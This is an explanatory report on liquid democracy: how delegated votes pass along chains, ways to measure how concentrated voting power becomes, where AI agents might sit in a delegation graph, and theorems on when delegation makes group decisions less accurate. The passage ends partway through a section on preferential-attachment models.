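# Transitive delegation to AI agents and the concentration of decision power

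## How votes pass along chains of delegates

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person either votes directly or delegates their vote to someone else. A delegate can cast the votes they have received or pass them on together with their own, and anyone who has delegated a vote can take it back. Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin, in *Liquid Democracy*, a reading list for researchers, describe the system as a hybrid of direct democracy, which becomes impractical when electorates are large and the questions complicated, and representative democracy, which limits how far voters can take part. They add that it is mostly intended for low-stakes decisions in mid-sized communities and organisations. Its best-known users are political parties. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in a mathematical analysis also titled *Liquid Democracy*, give the Pirate Party in Germany and Demoex in Sweden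 as examples.

In ordinary proxy voting, which is much older than liquid democracy, the proxy has to cast the vote. In liquid democracy, the proxy can name another proxy, and so on down a chain, which is called transitive delegation. The economist James Green-Armytage gives the main reason for wanting it in *Direct Democracy by Delegable Proxy*, which is that people can choose someone they know and trust personally without worrying that their vote will be wasted if that person has no time to study the question.

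### Origins

The earliest precursor of the idea is *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), a pamphlet by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson wanted a fair use for the votes a popular candidate receives beyond the number needed for a seat, and he made every vote the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer to other candidates or leave unused. Only candidates could transfer votes, and, as Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos point out in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a vote could move no more than one step. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a legislature in which each representative casts as many votes as there are people who chose them. According to Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, citizens could also choose themselves as their representative and vote "by wire" while watching a broadcast of the proceedings.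 Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, wanted voters to approve all legislation themselves or through a proxy, and he expected home computers to make this possible. The computer scientist Bryan Ford and Green-Armytage introduced chains of delegates. Ford's *Delegative Democracy* (2002) describes an organisation built from individually chosen vote transfers. Green-Armytage put no limit on the length of a chain and, in his announcement of the proposal, dated its earliest version to October 2003. Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, traces the term "liquid democracy" to a user called "sayke" on a long-defunct wiki, and according to Grossi and colleagues it acquired its present meaning only around 2009.

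### A worked example

Suppose the ten members of a housing cooperative have to decide whether to replace their boiler. Ada, Emma and Farid vote. Ben knows little about heating, so he delegates to Ada. Carla delegates to Ben, and Dev to Carla. Grace and Hugo delegate to each other. Iris delegates to Jonas, who forgets to vote or delegate.

| Member | What they do | Who casts their vote |
|---|---|---|
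| Ada | votes yes | Ada |
| Ben | delegates to Ada | Ada |
| Carla | delegates to Ben | Ada |
| Dev | delegates to Carla | Ada |
| Emma | votes no | Emma |
| Farid | votes no | Farid |
| Grace | delegates to Hugo | nobody |
| Hugo | delegates to Grace | nobody |
| Iris | delegates to Jonas | nobody |
| Jonas | neither votes nor delegates | nobody |

A delegation graph has an arrow from each delegator (the person handing over a vote) to the delegate they chose. Each member's vote follows the arrows until it reaches somebody who votes, called the final delegate or, in many papers, the "guru". Dev's vote goes to Carla, then to Ben, then to Ada, who casts it.

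A final delegate's voting weight is the number of votes they cast, their own included. In Christoff and Grossi's notation, the weight of person *i* is |{*j* : *j* R\* *i*}|, the number of people *j* from whom a path of zero or more delegations leads to *i*. Allowing zero delegations means that *i* is counted too. Ada has weight 4, Emma 1 and Farid 1. The cooperative votes four to two to replace the boiler, although two of the three people who voted directly were against it. Each person's vote counts once, and the votes of Ben, Carla and Dev are on Ada's side because of choices they made themselves.

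Four of the ten votes are not counted, a vote loss of 40 percent. In the simpler of the two cases, Jonas abstains, so both his vote and Iris's are lost. No arrow leaves him, so from the graph alone he looks like a final delegate of weight 2. Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, warn against reading graphs this way, because someone who has not delegated has not promised to vote.

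Grace and Hugo form a cycle in which each delegates to the other, so neither delegation reaches anyone who votes. How much this matters is in dispute. Christoff and Grossi calculated the chance that every member of an electorate delegates, leaving nobody to vote, when each picks at random among voting yes, voting no and delegating to any one of the others. Each of *n* voters then delegates with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so the chance that all of them do is ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))ⁿ, which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 percent, as the electorate grows. Nobody chooses delegates at random, and Christoff and Grossi say the figure is not a realistic estimate. The developers of LiquidFeedback, the software the German Pirate Party used, call circular delegation a "nonexistent problem", since a cycle dissolves as soon as anybody in it votes. If Grace votes, her delegation to Hugo lapses, his to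 her stands, and she casts two votes. Grossi and Nitsche write that some people set up such pairs on purpose, as insurance against forgetting to vote. This works only if at least one of the two remembers. If neither does, anyone who had delegated to Grace from outside the cycle would lose their vote as well, perhaps without knowing that the cycle existed. A later section covers backup delegates and other repairs.

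### Taking a vote back

In most versions of liquid democracy, a delegation takes effect only when the delegator does not vote. LiquidFeedback lets members recall a delegation if they lose confidence in the delegate. Members can also vote on a single question themselves, and the software then suspends the delegation for that question only.

Suppose Ben reads up on boilers the night before the count and votes no. Ada loses his vote, and she loses Carla's and Dev's too, because both of them reached her through him. Ben now casts three votes, Ada casts one, and the boiler stays by five votes to one. So a person in the middle of a chain can matter a great deal while casting no ballot at all, a fact that a list of final delegates would hide. Grossi and Nitsche build their case for transitive delegation on suspension of this kind: a delegate at the end of a long chain holds votes that anybody further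 up may take away. (Nitsche is a co-author of the standard book on LiquidFeedback, so he is defending a design he knows from the inside.)

Delegations can also differ in scope. A LiquidFeedback member can name one delegate for everything, another for a policy area and a third for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. Carla might delegate most decisions to Ben and the cooperative's finances to Emma, but vote directly on the bicycle shed. Each question therefore has its own delegation graph, and someone with a large voting weight on one question may have none on another.

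Ford expects delegation by topic to spread power out. In a country of a billion people, he reasons, each of a thousand members of parliament has a million times an ordinary citizen's power on every subject. If people delegated by topic, a specialist might have that much power on only about a millionth of the questions. His arithmetic assumes that people choose different delegates for different topics, and he concedes that celebrities might still collect large numbers of votes on all topics.

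### Three measures of concentration

Researchers measure how unequal the weights are in several ways. The simplest measure is the largest share, which is the biggest weight divided by all the votes counted. Ada has the biggest weight, with 4 of the 6 votes, so the largest share is 67 percent.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference in weight between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean weight. It is 0 when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one person in a large group holds all the weight. The cooperative's Gini coefficient is 0.80 over all ten members, counting the seven who cast nothing as 0, and 0.33 over the three final delegates alone. Both numbers are correct, so a Gini coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing whom it covers. The narrower version can mislead badly, because it would be 0 if two people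 held five votes each and nobody else held any.

To find the effective number of delegates, square each final delegate's share of the votes, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. For the cooperative, the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, their squares add up to 18/36, and the effective number is 2. By this measure, power is as concentrated as it would be with two delegates of equal weight. If all ten members had cast their own votes, the effective number would be 10.

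| Situation | Weights | Votes counted | Largest share | Gini, all ten members | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 67% | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Ben votes for himself | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 50% | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Grace and Jonas vote, Ben does not | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 40% | 0.64 | 3.8 |

Ada has the same weight in the last row as in the first, but her share has fallen from 67 to 40 percent because the four lost votes are back in the count. Vote loss can therefore make a delegate more dominant even when nobody new has delegated to them.

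None of the three measures captures voting power, meaning a participant's ability to change the outcome. With four votes out of six, Ada decides the matter alone, and Emma's and Farid's votes cannot change the result. With four out of ten, she needs an ally. A small difference in vote share can therefore determine whether a delegate always wins or has to persuade someone else.

### Where an AI agent can stand in the graph

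An AI agent here means a language model (a system trained to produce text) set up to act on somebody's behalf. It can hold several positions in a delegation graph, and the risk depends on the position.

An AI agent can be the final delegate of many people. Users might well delegate their votes to an agent that knows more about a topic than they do, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, warns that one capable agent could then gather transitive delegations from a great many of them. Something similar, though without the chains, may already exist in finance. The essay *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* mentions reports that JPMorgan is replacing its human proxy advisers with an AI system for votes attached to $7 trillion of client assets.

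A personal agent, by contrast, learns one person's views and either votes for that person alone or advises them on how to vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes such an assistant, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* reports on a trial in which such agents spoke for real people in discussions. If each of the cooperative's ten members has one, every agent has weight 1, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the effective number is 10. But if all ten agents run on the same language model and its estimate of the running costs of old boilers is wrong, all ten ballots may be wrong too. Measures computed from the delegation graph cannot detect this shared error.

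An agent may also choose a delegate for its owner instead of voting itself. Voting advice applications, websites that match people's opinions with candidates, are a modest precedent. Ford cites a 2012 survey in which 20 to 40 percent of the electorate in several European countries had used one. He thinks delegation to algorithms is risky but impossible to prevent, and he would require the code and the number of voters who rely on it to be public. If one popular agent recommended Ada to everyone who asked, she could become a super-voter, with far more voting weight than most others, without campaigning.

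Finally, an agent can be a middle link like Ben, passing on the votes it receives without casting any itself. It could redirect all of those votes by changing its own delegate. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), software does both the choosing and the passing on. A language model answers the same question many times, groups of its answers act as the voters, and each group spreads its vote over the others according to how similar their texts are. No human votes in that system, so it is relevant to accuracy but hardly at all to political power.

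### Delegated votes and delegated tasks

Much of the writing on AI agents uses "delegation" to mean handing over tasks rather than votes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as a series of decisions about who does which task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. For example, a person asks an agent to arrange a trip, and that agent asks another to book the hotel. These requests also form chains, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that in a long chain each agent will act as an "unthinking router" and pass along a misunderstood request without questioning it.

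That danger also applies to an agent that passes votes on, but delegated tasks involve no ballot. An agent given tasks by three people has three jobs to do, whereas an agent given their votes on the boiler has three votes in a single decision, and other members may lose because of it. Studies of delegated tasks can therefore help to show how reliable the links of a chain are, but not that voting weight accumulates.

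### What the evidence has to answer

Researchers study whether power concentrates when people or agents can pass votes along chains, and if so, whether decisions get worse.

Critics tend to raise two objections together. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), for instance, objects that people struggle to judge potential delegates and that delegation concentrates influence. But concentrated influence does not necessarily make decisions worse. If Ada is the only member who understands boilers, her four votes may well improve the decision. If her judgement is no better than Emma's or Farid's, the cooperative has swapped several independent opinions for one. Theorists disagree about which case is typical. Papasotiropoulos and Schmidt-Kraepelin cite earlier work in which concentration can make a group markedly less accurate even though everybody delegates to someone more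 competent, and a newer paper that gives conditions under which delegation beats direct voting.

Calling a result "worse" also requires a standard. Accuracy, the probability that the group finds the right answer, suits questions that have one, such as whether a new boiler would pay for itself within ten years. When the question is a matter of taste, such as what colour to paint the stairwell, a fairer test is whether the result matches what the members would have chosen if they had all voted themselves.

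## Theorems on when delegation makes group decisions less accurate

Most theorems about the accuracy of delegation deal with questions that have a right answer, such as whether the cooperative's new boiler would pay for itself. Most of these theorems start from the model set up in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2021). In this model, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter *i* has a competence *p*ᵢ, the probability that *i* would vote for the correct option, and voters err independently. Voters are connected in a social network, and each delegates only to a neighbour whose competence is higher than their own by at least a fixed margin α. The option with more voting weight wins.

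The rule about delegates is generous, since real people often misjudge who the experts are. Kahng and colleagues adopted it on purpose. They wanted to know whether delegation could do harm, and a proof that it can is more telling if nobody in the model ever chooses a worse delegate. (The rule also makes cycles impossible, because competence goes up with every step.)

### The Condorcet jury theorem

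Delegation can improve little on direct voting when the group is large. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, states that if voters are independent and each is right with a probability above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right with probability 2/3, the majority is right 74.1 percent of the time in a group of three, 85.5 percent in a group of nine and more than 99.9 percent in a group of 101.

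This happens because independent mistakes partly cancel out. The expected number of right votes grows in proportion to the number of voters *n*, while the typical deviation from it grows only in proportion to √*n*. Among 10,000 voters with a competence of 2/3, the expected number of right votes is 6,667, give or take about 47, so a wrong majority is practically impossible. If their competence were 1/3 instead, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

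Delegation makes individual errors less likely to cancel out, because all the votes that one person casts are right or wrong together. If final delegates vote independently, and delegate *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and probability *p*ᵢ of being right, the variance of the number of right votes is Σ *w*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The weights are squared, so one delegate with 100 votes adds as much variance as 10,000 equally competent people who vote for themselves.

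### The star

In the simplest example of delegation making a group less accurate, everybody knows the same well-informed person. Kahng and colleagues describe a star-shaped network with a central voter of competence 4/5 and outer voters of competence 2/3 who can delegate only to the centre. Suppose there are eight outer voters, for nine voters in all.

If all nine vote, they need five right votes. At least five of the eight outer voters are right with probability 0.741, and then the central voter makes no difference. Exactly four of them are right with probability 0.171, and then the central voter decides. The group's accuracy is therefore 0.741 + 0.171 × 0.8 = 0.878, or 87.8 percent. If all eight delegate, the central voter decides alone and the accuracy is 80 percent. The cases in between are instructive too:

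| Outer voters who delegate | Weight of the central voter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 87.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 87.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 85.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 82.3% |
| 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 80.0% |

The first delegation does not make the group less accurate. The central voter's odds of being right are 4 to 1, the square of an outer voter's 2 to 1, so if voters are independent, the central voter's opinion should count exactly as much as those of two outer voters. The next three delegations give the central voter more weight than this justifies. After the fourth, the central voter has a majority, so further delegations do not affect the group's decision.

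In this example, delegation makes each delegated vote more likely to be right. When all eight delegate, the expected number of right votes rises from 6.1 to 7.2 out of nine. But the standard deviation of that number rises from 1.4 to 3.6, and the effective number of delegates falls from nine to one. The gap in accuracy widens as the star grows, because direct voting approaches 100 percent accuracy by the jury theorem while full delegation stays at 80 percent.

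No vote in the star moves more than one step, so ordinary proxy voting would reduce accuracy just as much. Chains of delegation give votes more ways to reach the same person.

### The impossibility theorem

Kahng and colleagues proved that if voters decide for themselves when to delegate, no rule for making that decision is safe in every network. This includes rules such as never delegating if they know just one expert.

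In their terms, a delegation mechanism is any rule that determines who delegates to whom, possibly with some randomness. It is local if each voter's choice depends only on who their neighbours are and which of them clear the margin α. Direct voting is local, and so is the rule "delegate to a random neighbour who clears the margin". The rule "delegate to such a neighbour only if they will vote themselves" is not local, because a voter would have to know whether each neighbour will vote or delegate.

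The gain of a mechanism *M* on a network *G* is the difference it makes to accuracy,

gain(*M*, *G*) = *P*ᴹ(*G*) − *P*ᴰ(*G*),

where *P*ᴹ is the probability that the group is right under *M* and *P*ᴰ the probability that it is right under direct voting. Kahng and colleagues set two requirements:

- Positive gain: there is some γ > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large *n*, at least one network of *n* voters has a gain of at least γ.
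- Do no harm: for every ε > 0, the gain is at least −ε in all sufficiently large networks.

No local mechanism meets both requirements, even though each is weak. A mechanism has positive gain if it makes decisions more accurate in at least some cases. Do no harm allows losses of accuracy in small groups, such as the nine-person star, as long as the losses vanish in large ones.

The proof starts from a situation in which some voter delegates, which must exist if the mechanism has positive gain. Suppose a voter delegates with probability ρ > 0 when *k* of their *m* neighbours clear the margin. Because the mechanism is local, every other voter in that situation delegates with the same probability, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Kahng and colleagues therefore construct a network in which a huge number of voters are in that situation and the same *k* experts clear the margin for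 all of them. About a fraction ρ of these voters delegate, and all their votes end up with those few experts.

The network also contains many isolated voters. Kahng and colleagues set these voters' competence so that direct voting almost always succeeds, but by a margin smaller than the number of right votes that delegation removes. If all *k* experts are wrong, the people who still vote for themselves cast too few right votes to outweigh them, and the group is wrong. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the experts' competence. Because *k* stays the same as the network grows, the loss in accuracy never shrinks to zero.

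The loss in accuracy may still be tiny. If the margin α is close to zero, the experts in this construction are right about three times in four, so the loss is about 25 percentage points with one expert but only 0.1 points with five. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every network, but it doesn't show that delegation seriously reduces accuracy in an ordinary one. Kahng and colleagues left that question to later research.

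The experts in the construction are equally good, so knowing which is best would not help, but knowing how many votes each already holds would. Kahng and colleagues showed that a central authority that caps voting weight can meet both requirements under mild conditions. A later section covers this remedy.

### Stronger negative results

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, doubted that people would reliably delegate to someone more competent. A voter with a 10 percent chance of being right is in effect 90 percent sure of the wrong answer, so someone with a 70 percent chance of being right looks badly misinformed to that voter. They therefore changed the rule so that voters who are usually right can delegate only to someone who is right more often, and voters who are usually wrong can delegate only to someone who is wrong more often.

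Under this rule, they compared local mechanisms with two extremes, direct voting and having everyone who can delegate do so to a single person. For every local mechanism, they found a case in which the better of the two extremes beats it by almost 1/2 − α. Their network consists of one potential delegate, many followers who are right about half the time, and isolated partisans who always vote the same way. In one version, the right answer trails so far among the partisans that it wins only if the delegate and every follower vote for it. The followers should then all delegate, because the delegate has about an even chance of being right, while the followers would almost never all be right if they voted themselves. In the other version, the right answer needs slightly fewer than half of the followers' votes, so they should all vote themselves and will almost certainly succeed. Followers can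 see the delegate but not the partisans, so they cannot tell which version they are in.

Caragiannis and Micha also showed that delegating to someone less competent can make a group much more accurate. Suppose there are 1,001 voters, of whom 500 are always wrong. The other 501 form a star in which each outer voter is right 99 percent of the time and the centre 98 percent. If everyone votes, the right answer wins only if all 501 are right, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. If the 500 outer voters delegate to the centre, that one person holds a bare majority and the group is right 98 percent of the time. Concentration helps here because it replaces 501 separate chances of error with one.

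A smaller example of theirs shows how delegations interact. Five voters, A to E, have competences of 100, 50, 70, 60 and 50 percent, and a direct majority vote is right 79.5 percent of the time. If D delegates to the less competent B, accuracy drops to 67.5 percent. If E delegates to C instead, it drops slightly, to 79 percent. But if both delegate, accuracy rises to 85 percent, because B and C then hold two votes each and A is always right, so the group is right whenever B or C is. Neither D nor E could predict this from their own delegate's competence.

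Caragiannis and Micha proved that finding the most accurate set of delegations is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in all cases unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Even getting within 1/16 of the best possible accuracy is NP-hard. They question whether voters acting separately can find good delegations when a coordinator who knows everything cannot reliably do so.

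Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that all of this has little or no relevance to the real world. They argue that people choose delegates by trust and reputation, mostly long before a particular question comes up, when they have no opinion on it that a delegate could confirm. A student who is wrong about a mathematical problem would still give their vote to the professor. Butterworth and Booth estimate that the rule about confirming one's own opinion does not apply to 99 percent of delegations. They extrapolated this figure from German Pirate Party data, and acknowledge that the data do not distinguish delegations made in advance from those made for a particular vote.

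Butterworth and Booth's argument about trust is plausible, and it weakens the case for Caragiannis and Micha's modified rule. They are also right that a group doesn't need the best possible delegations if it is almost sure to succeed anyway. But the star example still holds, because everybody in it trusts the right person and the group still does worse. Butterworth and Booth also expect voters to learn over time which experts deserve their trust, but voters can learn this only if the right answers eventually become known.

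### How much concentration a large group can bear

The negative results rely on networks designed to make delegation fail. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) studies voters who delegate somewhat haphazardly but not foolishly. Its model has no social network, so anyone can delegate to anyone, and each voter's competence *p*ᵢ is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Voter *i* delegates with probability *q*(*p*ᵢ), and φ(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) gives the relative chance that *i* then picks *j*. Voters do not have to know anybody's competence, since the functions only describe how competence influences their behaviour. Delegations can form cycles, and the model assumes the worst case by treating every vote in a cycle as wrong.

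They also restated the two requirements in terms of probability. "Do no harm" now means that a loss larger than ε becomes very unlikely as the electorate grows. "Positive gain" means that, for at least one distribution of competence, delegation almost certainly takes the group from being nearly sure to decide wrongly to being nearly sure to decide correctly.

They proved that a model does no harm if two conditions hold with a probability that approaches 1:

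1. The largest voting weight is at most *C*(*n*), where *C*(*n*)/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows.
2. Delegation raises the expected number of right votes, Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ compared with Σ *p*ᵢ, by at least a fixed fraction of *n*.

The variance formula explains why these are enough. If nobody's weight exceeds *C*, the standard deviation of the number of right votes is at most ½√(*Cn*). In an electorate of 10,000, that limit is 500 votes if the largest weight is 100, and 2,500 votes if the largest weight is 2,500. Suppose delegation adds 1,000 to the expected number of right votes. When the largest weight is 100, that improvement is at least two standard deviations, so chance will seldom erase it, but when the largest weight is 2,500, it may be less than half a standard deviation.

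The share of the votes that one person can safely hold therefore depends on the size of the group. A largest weight of √*n* satisfies the first condition, and this is 100 votes out of 10,000 (1 percent) but 1,000 out of a million (0.1 percent). The condition fails if a delegate keeps 1 percent of all votes no matter how large the electorate becomes. Such a delegate may do no harm, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

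Berinsky and colleagues then showed that three models of behaviour satisfy both conditions and also have positive gain:

| Model | Who delegates | Whom they choose | Largest weight in a large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | everyone with the same probability *p* < 1 | a more competent voter at random | below *n*ᵟ, for some δ < 1 |
| Confidence-based | less competent voters more often | any voter at random | at most a constant times log *n* |
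| General continuous | everyone with the same probability *p* < 1 | any voter, with more competent ones likelier | at most a constant times log *n* |

In the confidence-based model, people choose delegates without knowing how competent they are. The group still benefits because the people who keep voting are better informed than the average member. The result is more robust than it may look, since it depends on people having some idea of their own limits but doesn't require them to recognise an expert.

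The result depends more heavily on what the models leave out. Any voter can choose any other, which excludes a star network, where thousands of people know only one expert. In the general continuous model, the function φ is continuous and always above zero, so there is a fixed limit on how many times more attractive one voter can be than another. People also choose independently, without regard to how many votes a delegate already holds, which excludes herding (choosing a delegate because others visibly have). A celebrity whose appeal grows with the size of the audience would break these assumptions. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), the earlier version of the work, concluded that decentralised mechanisms "are inherently self-regulatory". In the 2025 version, "are" has become "can be", which is closer to what the theorems support.

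The theorems also describe what happens as the electorate grows without limit, and even large electorates can be far from that limit. A formula in the proof for the upward model gives the most competent voter an expected weight of roughly *n*ᵖ. Among 1,000 people, that is about 36 votes if half of them delegate and about 521, more than half of the total, if 90 percent do. Even among a million people, a delegation rate of 90 percent would give the most competent voter about a quarter of all votes on average.

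Whether this reduces accuracy depends on how competent the best voter is. Suppose competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. A direct majority of 1,000 voters is right about 99.9 percent of the time, whereas a delegate with more than half the votes is right at most 60 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because the largest share still tends to zero, but it does so slowly when nearly everyone delegates. Berinsky and colleagues support their assumptions about *q* and φ with experiments, which a later section describes. The groups had between 14 and 50 participants, so the experiments cannot show how votes gather in a large electorate.

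### Networks in which delegation is safe

Models in which anyone can delegate to anyone have no hubs by assumption. In *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) instead limited delegation to neighbours in a social network and studied which network structures ensure that it does no harm. In their simplest mechanism, voters know which neighbours are more competent than they are by at least the margin α, and delegate to one of them at random if there are enough of them. They proved that this does no harm when everyone knows everyone, or when each person knows the same number of randomly selected others. Under further conditions on competence, they extended the result to networks in which nobody has very many neighbours and to networks in which nobody has very few.

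These results depend on two general conditions. The first is that very few voters delegate. If all competences lie strictly between some β and 1 − β, so that nobody is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, then fewer than *n*^(1/2 − ε) delegations do no harm in the limit, whoever receives them. This is because the number of correct votes in a direct vote already varies by an amount of order √*n*. In an electorate of a million whose members are right about half the time, it varies by about 500, so a few dozen delegations will very rarely change the winner.

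The other condition limits the largest weight. It is similar to the one in Berinsky and colleagues' theorem but applies to any network. If no weight exceeds *w*, the number of right votes almost always stays within about √(*n*^(1 + ε)*w*) of its expected value.

Under both conditions, the result does not depend on a handful of people. Chatterjee and colleagues describe both as ways to preserve enough variance in the outcome. That description fits the condition on few delegations, because the natural variation of a direct vote is much larger than the effect of moving a few votes. It is misleading for the limit on weight, which works by keeping the variation of the delegated vote small.

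Some of the safe networks are very sparse. Each delegation raises competence by at least α, so a chain can have no more than 1/α steps. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, a final delegate can collect at most roughly Δ^(1/α) votes. To keep this number small compared with the number of voters, *n*, the do-no-harm theorem for such networks requires Δ to be below about *n*^(α/2). With a million voters, that allows two neighbours each if α is 0.1 and about eight if α is 0.3. Most people know more than eight others, so the theorem covers few real communities unless voters delegate only to people far more competent than they are.

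Chatterjee and colleagues also proved a stronger version of positive gain, in which delegation helps in every network of a given type, rather than just one, as long as enough people delegate. They assume that average competence is just below 1/2, so direct voting usually fails and a small improvement is enough to reverse the result. They conclude that, in general, delegation works best where people do not differ too much in their number of connections, and they leave it to future research to check whether real social networks are like that.

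### News that arrives after people have delegated

All the models discussed so far represent a voter's competence as a single number. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, August 2026) considers what happens if public information appears after people have delegated but before the delegates vote. In one example, members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a body run by votes of those who hold its blockchain tokens, choose delegates before a security audit is published. The audit may make some delegates more reliable and mislead others.

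In this model there are two kinds of news, and each voter has a separate competence for each. Suppose both kinds are equally likely. One volatile voter is always right after the first kind and right 40 percent of the time after the second, for an average of 70 percent. Everyone else is right 60 percent of the time after either kind. If people delegate to whoever has the higher average, they all choose the volatile voter, and accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent to 70 percent overall and 40 percent after the second kind of news.

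This example combines two problems, concentrated power and errors with a common cause. A delegate who was right 70 percent of the time regardless of the news would cause exactly the same overall loss, because everyone has delegated to one person, as in the star. To isolate the second problem, suppose that a tenth of a large electorate is volatile, with a competence of 100 percent after the first kind of news and 30 percent after the second, and that the rest again have a competence of 60 percent. If everyone votes, the expected share of right votes is 64 percent after the first kind of news and 57 percent after the second, so the group almost always succeeds. If the others instead delegate evenly to the volatile voters, each volatile voter has a weight of ten. The average competence behind a vote rises from 60.5 to 65 percent, and nobody holds much power. But because the delegates' errors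 have a common cause, the group is almost certainly wrong after the second kind of news, and its overall accuracy drops to about half.

Average competence can also mislead in the opposite direction, since delegating to voters with a lower average can make the group more accurate. In another example by Gilbert and colleagues, half of the voters have a competence of 60 percent whatever the news, and the other half have a competence of 30 or 100 percent depending on the news. The second group has the higher average, 65 percent. If everyone votes, the expected share of right votes is 45 percent after one kind of news and 80 percent after the other, so the electorate succeeds about half the time. If each voter in the second group delegates to a different voter in the first, the expected share is 60 percent in both cases, and the electorate almost always succeeds.

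Gilbert and colleagues propose three delegation rules that take the news into account. The first two are local. The most cautious lets voters delegate only to neighbours who are better by a set margin whichever kind of news arrives. It keeps the simpler model's guarantees if those still hold when voters choose from a smaller set of suitable neighbours, but few people may qualify if the news reverses who is more reliable. A more permissive rule also accepts neighbours who are much better in one case and at most slightly worse in the other, using chance to balance the two types. It raises expected competence in both cases, but the group can still do worse unless weights are well spread. The third rule is not local, because voters exchange messages over several rounds to find chains that end with someone better in both cases. This takes more communication, and the limit on weights holds only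 if few people can delegate directly to any one voter.

All three rules require voters to judge how a neighbour would compare with them given news that has not yet arrived, and voters may not have the information to do so. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a reputation or certification system could supply these comparisons, but they do not explain how the system would obtain them.

### What the theorems leave out

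Many political questions have no right answer in the model's sense. Kahng and colleagues give the example of two economic policies, one of which is objectively better if people agree on a measure such as national income in ten years. If they disagree about the measure, a delegate who predicts income perfectly may still vote against the wishes of the people who delegated to them. Green-Armytage's model suits such disputes better because it places voters on a line according to their opinions. Kahng and colleagues report that he proved that delegation, including transitive delegation, can only bring the vote cast for a person closer to that person's position. He also observed that correlated votes can still move the group's decision away from what its members want, but he did not analyse this formally.

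Competence is also fixed for each person in these models, when it depends partly on effort. *On rational delegations in liquid democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2019) analyses the choice facing voters who want an accurate vote but have to invest effort to cast one. It looks for Nash equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Kahng and colleagues note that this approach provides only weak bounds on accuracy in their own setting. The effect of delegation on effort could raise or lower accuracy, because someone who holds 500 votes has more reason to study the question than someone who holds one, while a delegator has less reason to study it. A delegate with 500 votes is also a more attractive target for bribery or pressure, which none of these accuracy theorems accounts for.

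Finally, shared errors change how delegation compares with direct voting. The work on public news covers one source of shared errors, but people also read the same newspapers and trust the same websites. If any two voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among 1,000 people varies about as much as it would among ten independent voters. Direct voting is then much less reliable than the jury theorem suggests, and delegating to a few people loses less independence. The accuracy a group loses by concentrating its votes therefore depends on how independent its members were. For groups of AI agents, that depends on how often language models make the same mistakes, which a later section examines.

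## Models of how votes gather on a few delegates and how much power they gain

According to Berinsky and colleagues' theorems, delegation is safe in a large group if it raises average competence and nobody's voting weight grows too fast as the group grows. How fast the largest weight grows depends on how people choose their delegates, especially on whether they prefer delegates who are already popular. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) models this process. It focuses on the voter with the most weight because such "super-voters" had caused a controversy in the German Pirate Party and can make deals with one another in private.

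### Preferential attachment

A network grows by preferential attachment if newcomers are more likely to connect to people who already have many connections. Gölz and colleagues adapted this idea to delegation:

1. The group starts with one member, who votes.
2. Other members join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability *d* and otherwise votes.
3. A newcomer who delegates names *k* of the earlier members. The chance of naming a particular member is proportional to (*m* + 1)^γ, where *m* is the number of times that earlier newcomers have named that member.

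The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much popularity matters. If γ is 0, newcomers ignore popularity. If γ is 1, a member with three delegators is four times as attractive as a member with none. If γ is 2, that member is sixteen times as attractive.

Suppose that Ada founded the housing cooperative, Ben delegated to her, and Carla delegated to Ben. Emma then joined and chose to vote for herself, so Ada has a weight of 3 and Emma a weight of 1. A fifth member now wants to delegate. If γ is 0, the newcomer ignores popularity and is equally likely to choose any of the four. A vote delegated to Ada, Ben or Carla ends up with Ada, so she has a 75 percent chance of getting the newcomer's vote. That chance rises to 83 percent if γ is 1 and to 90 percent if γ is 2.

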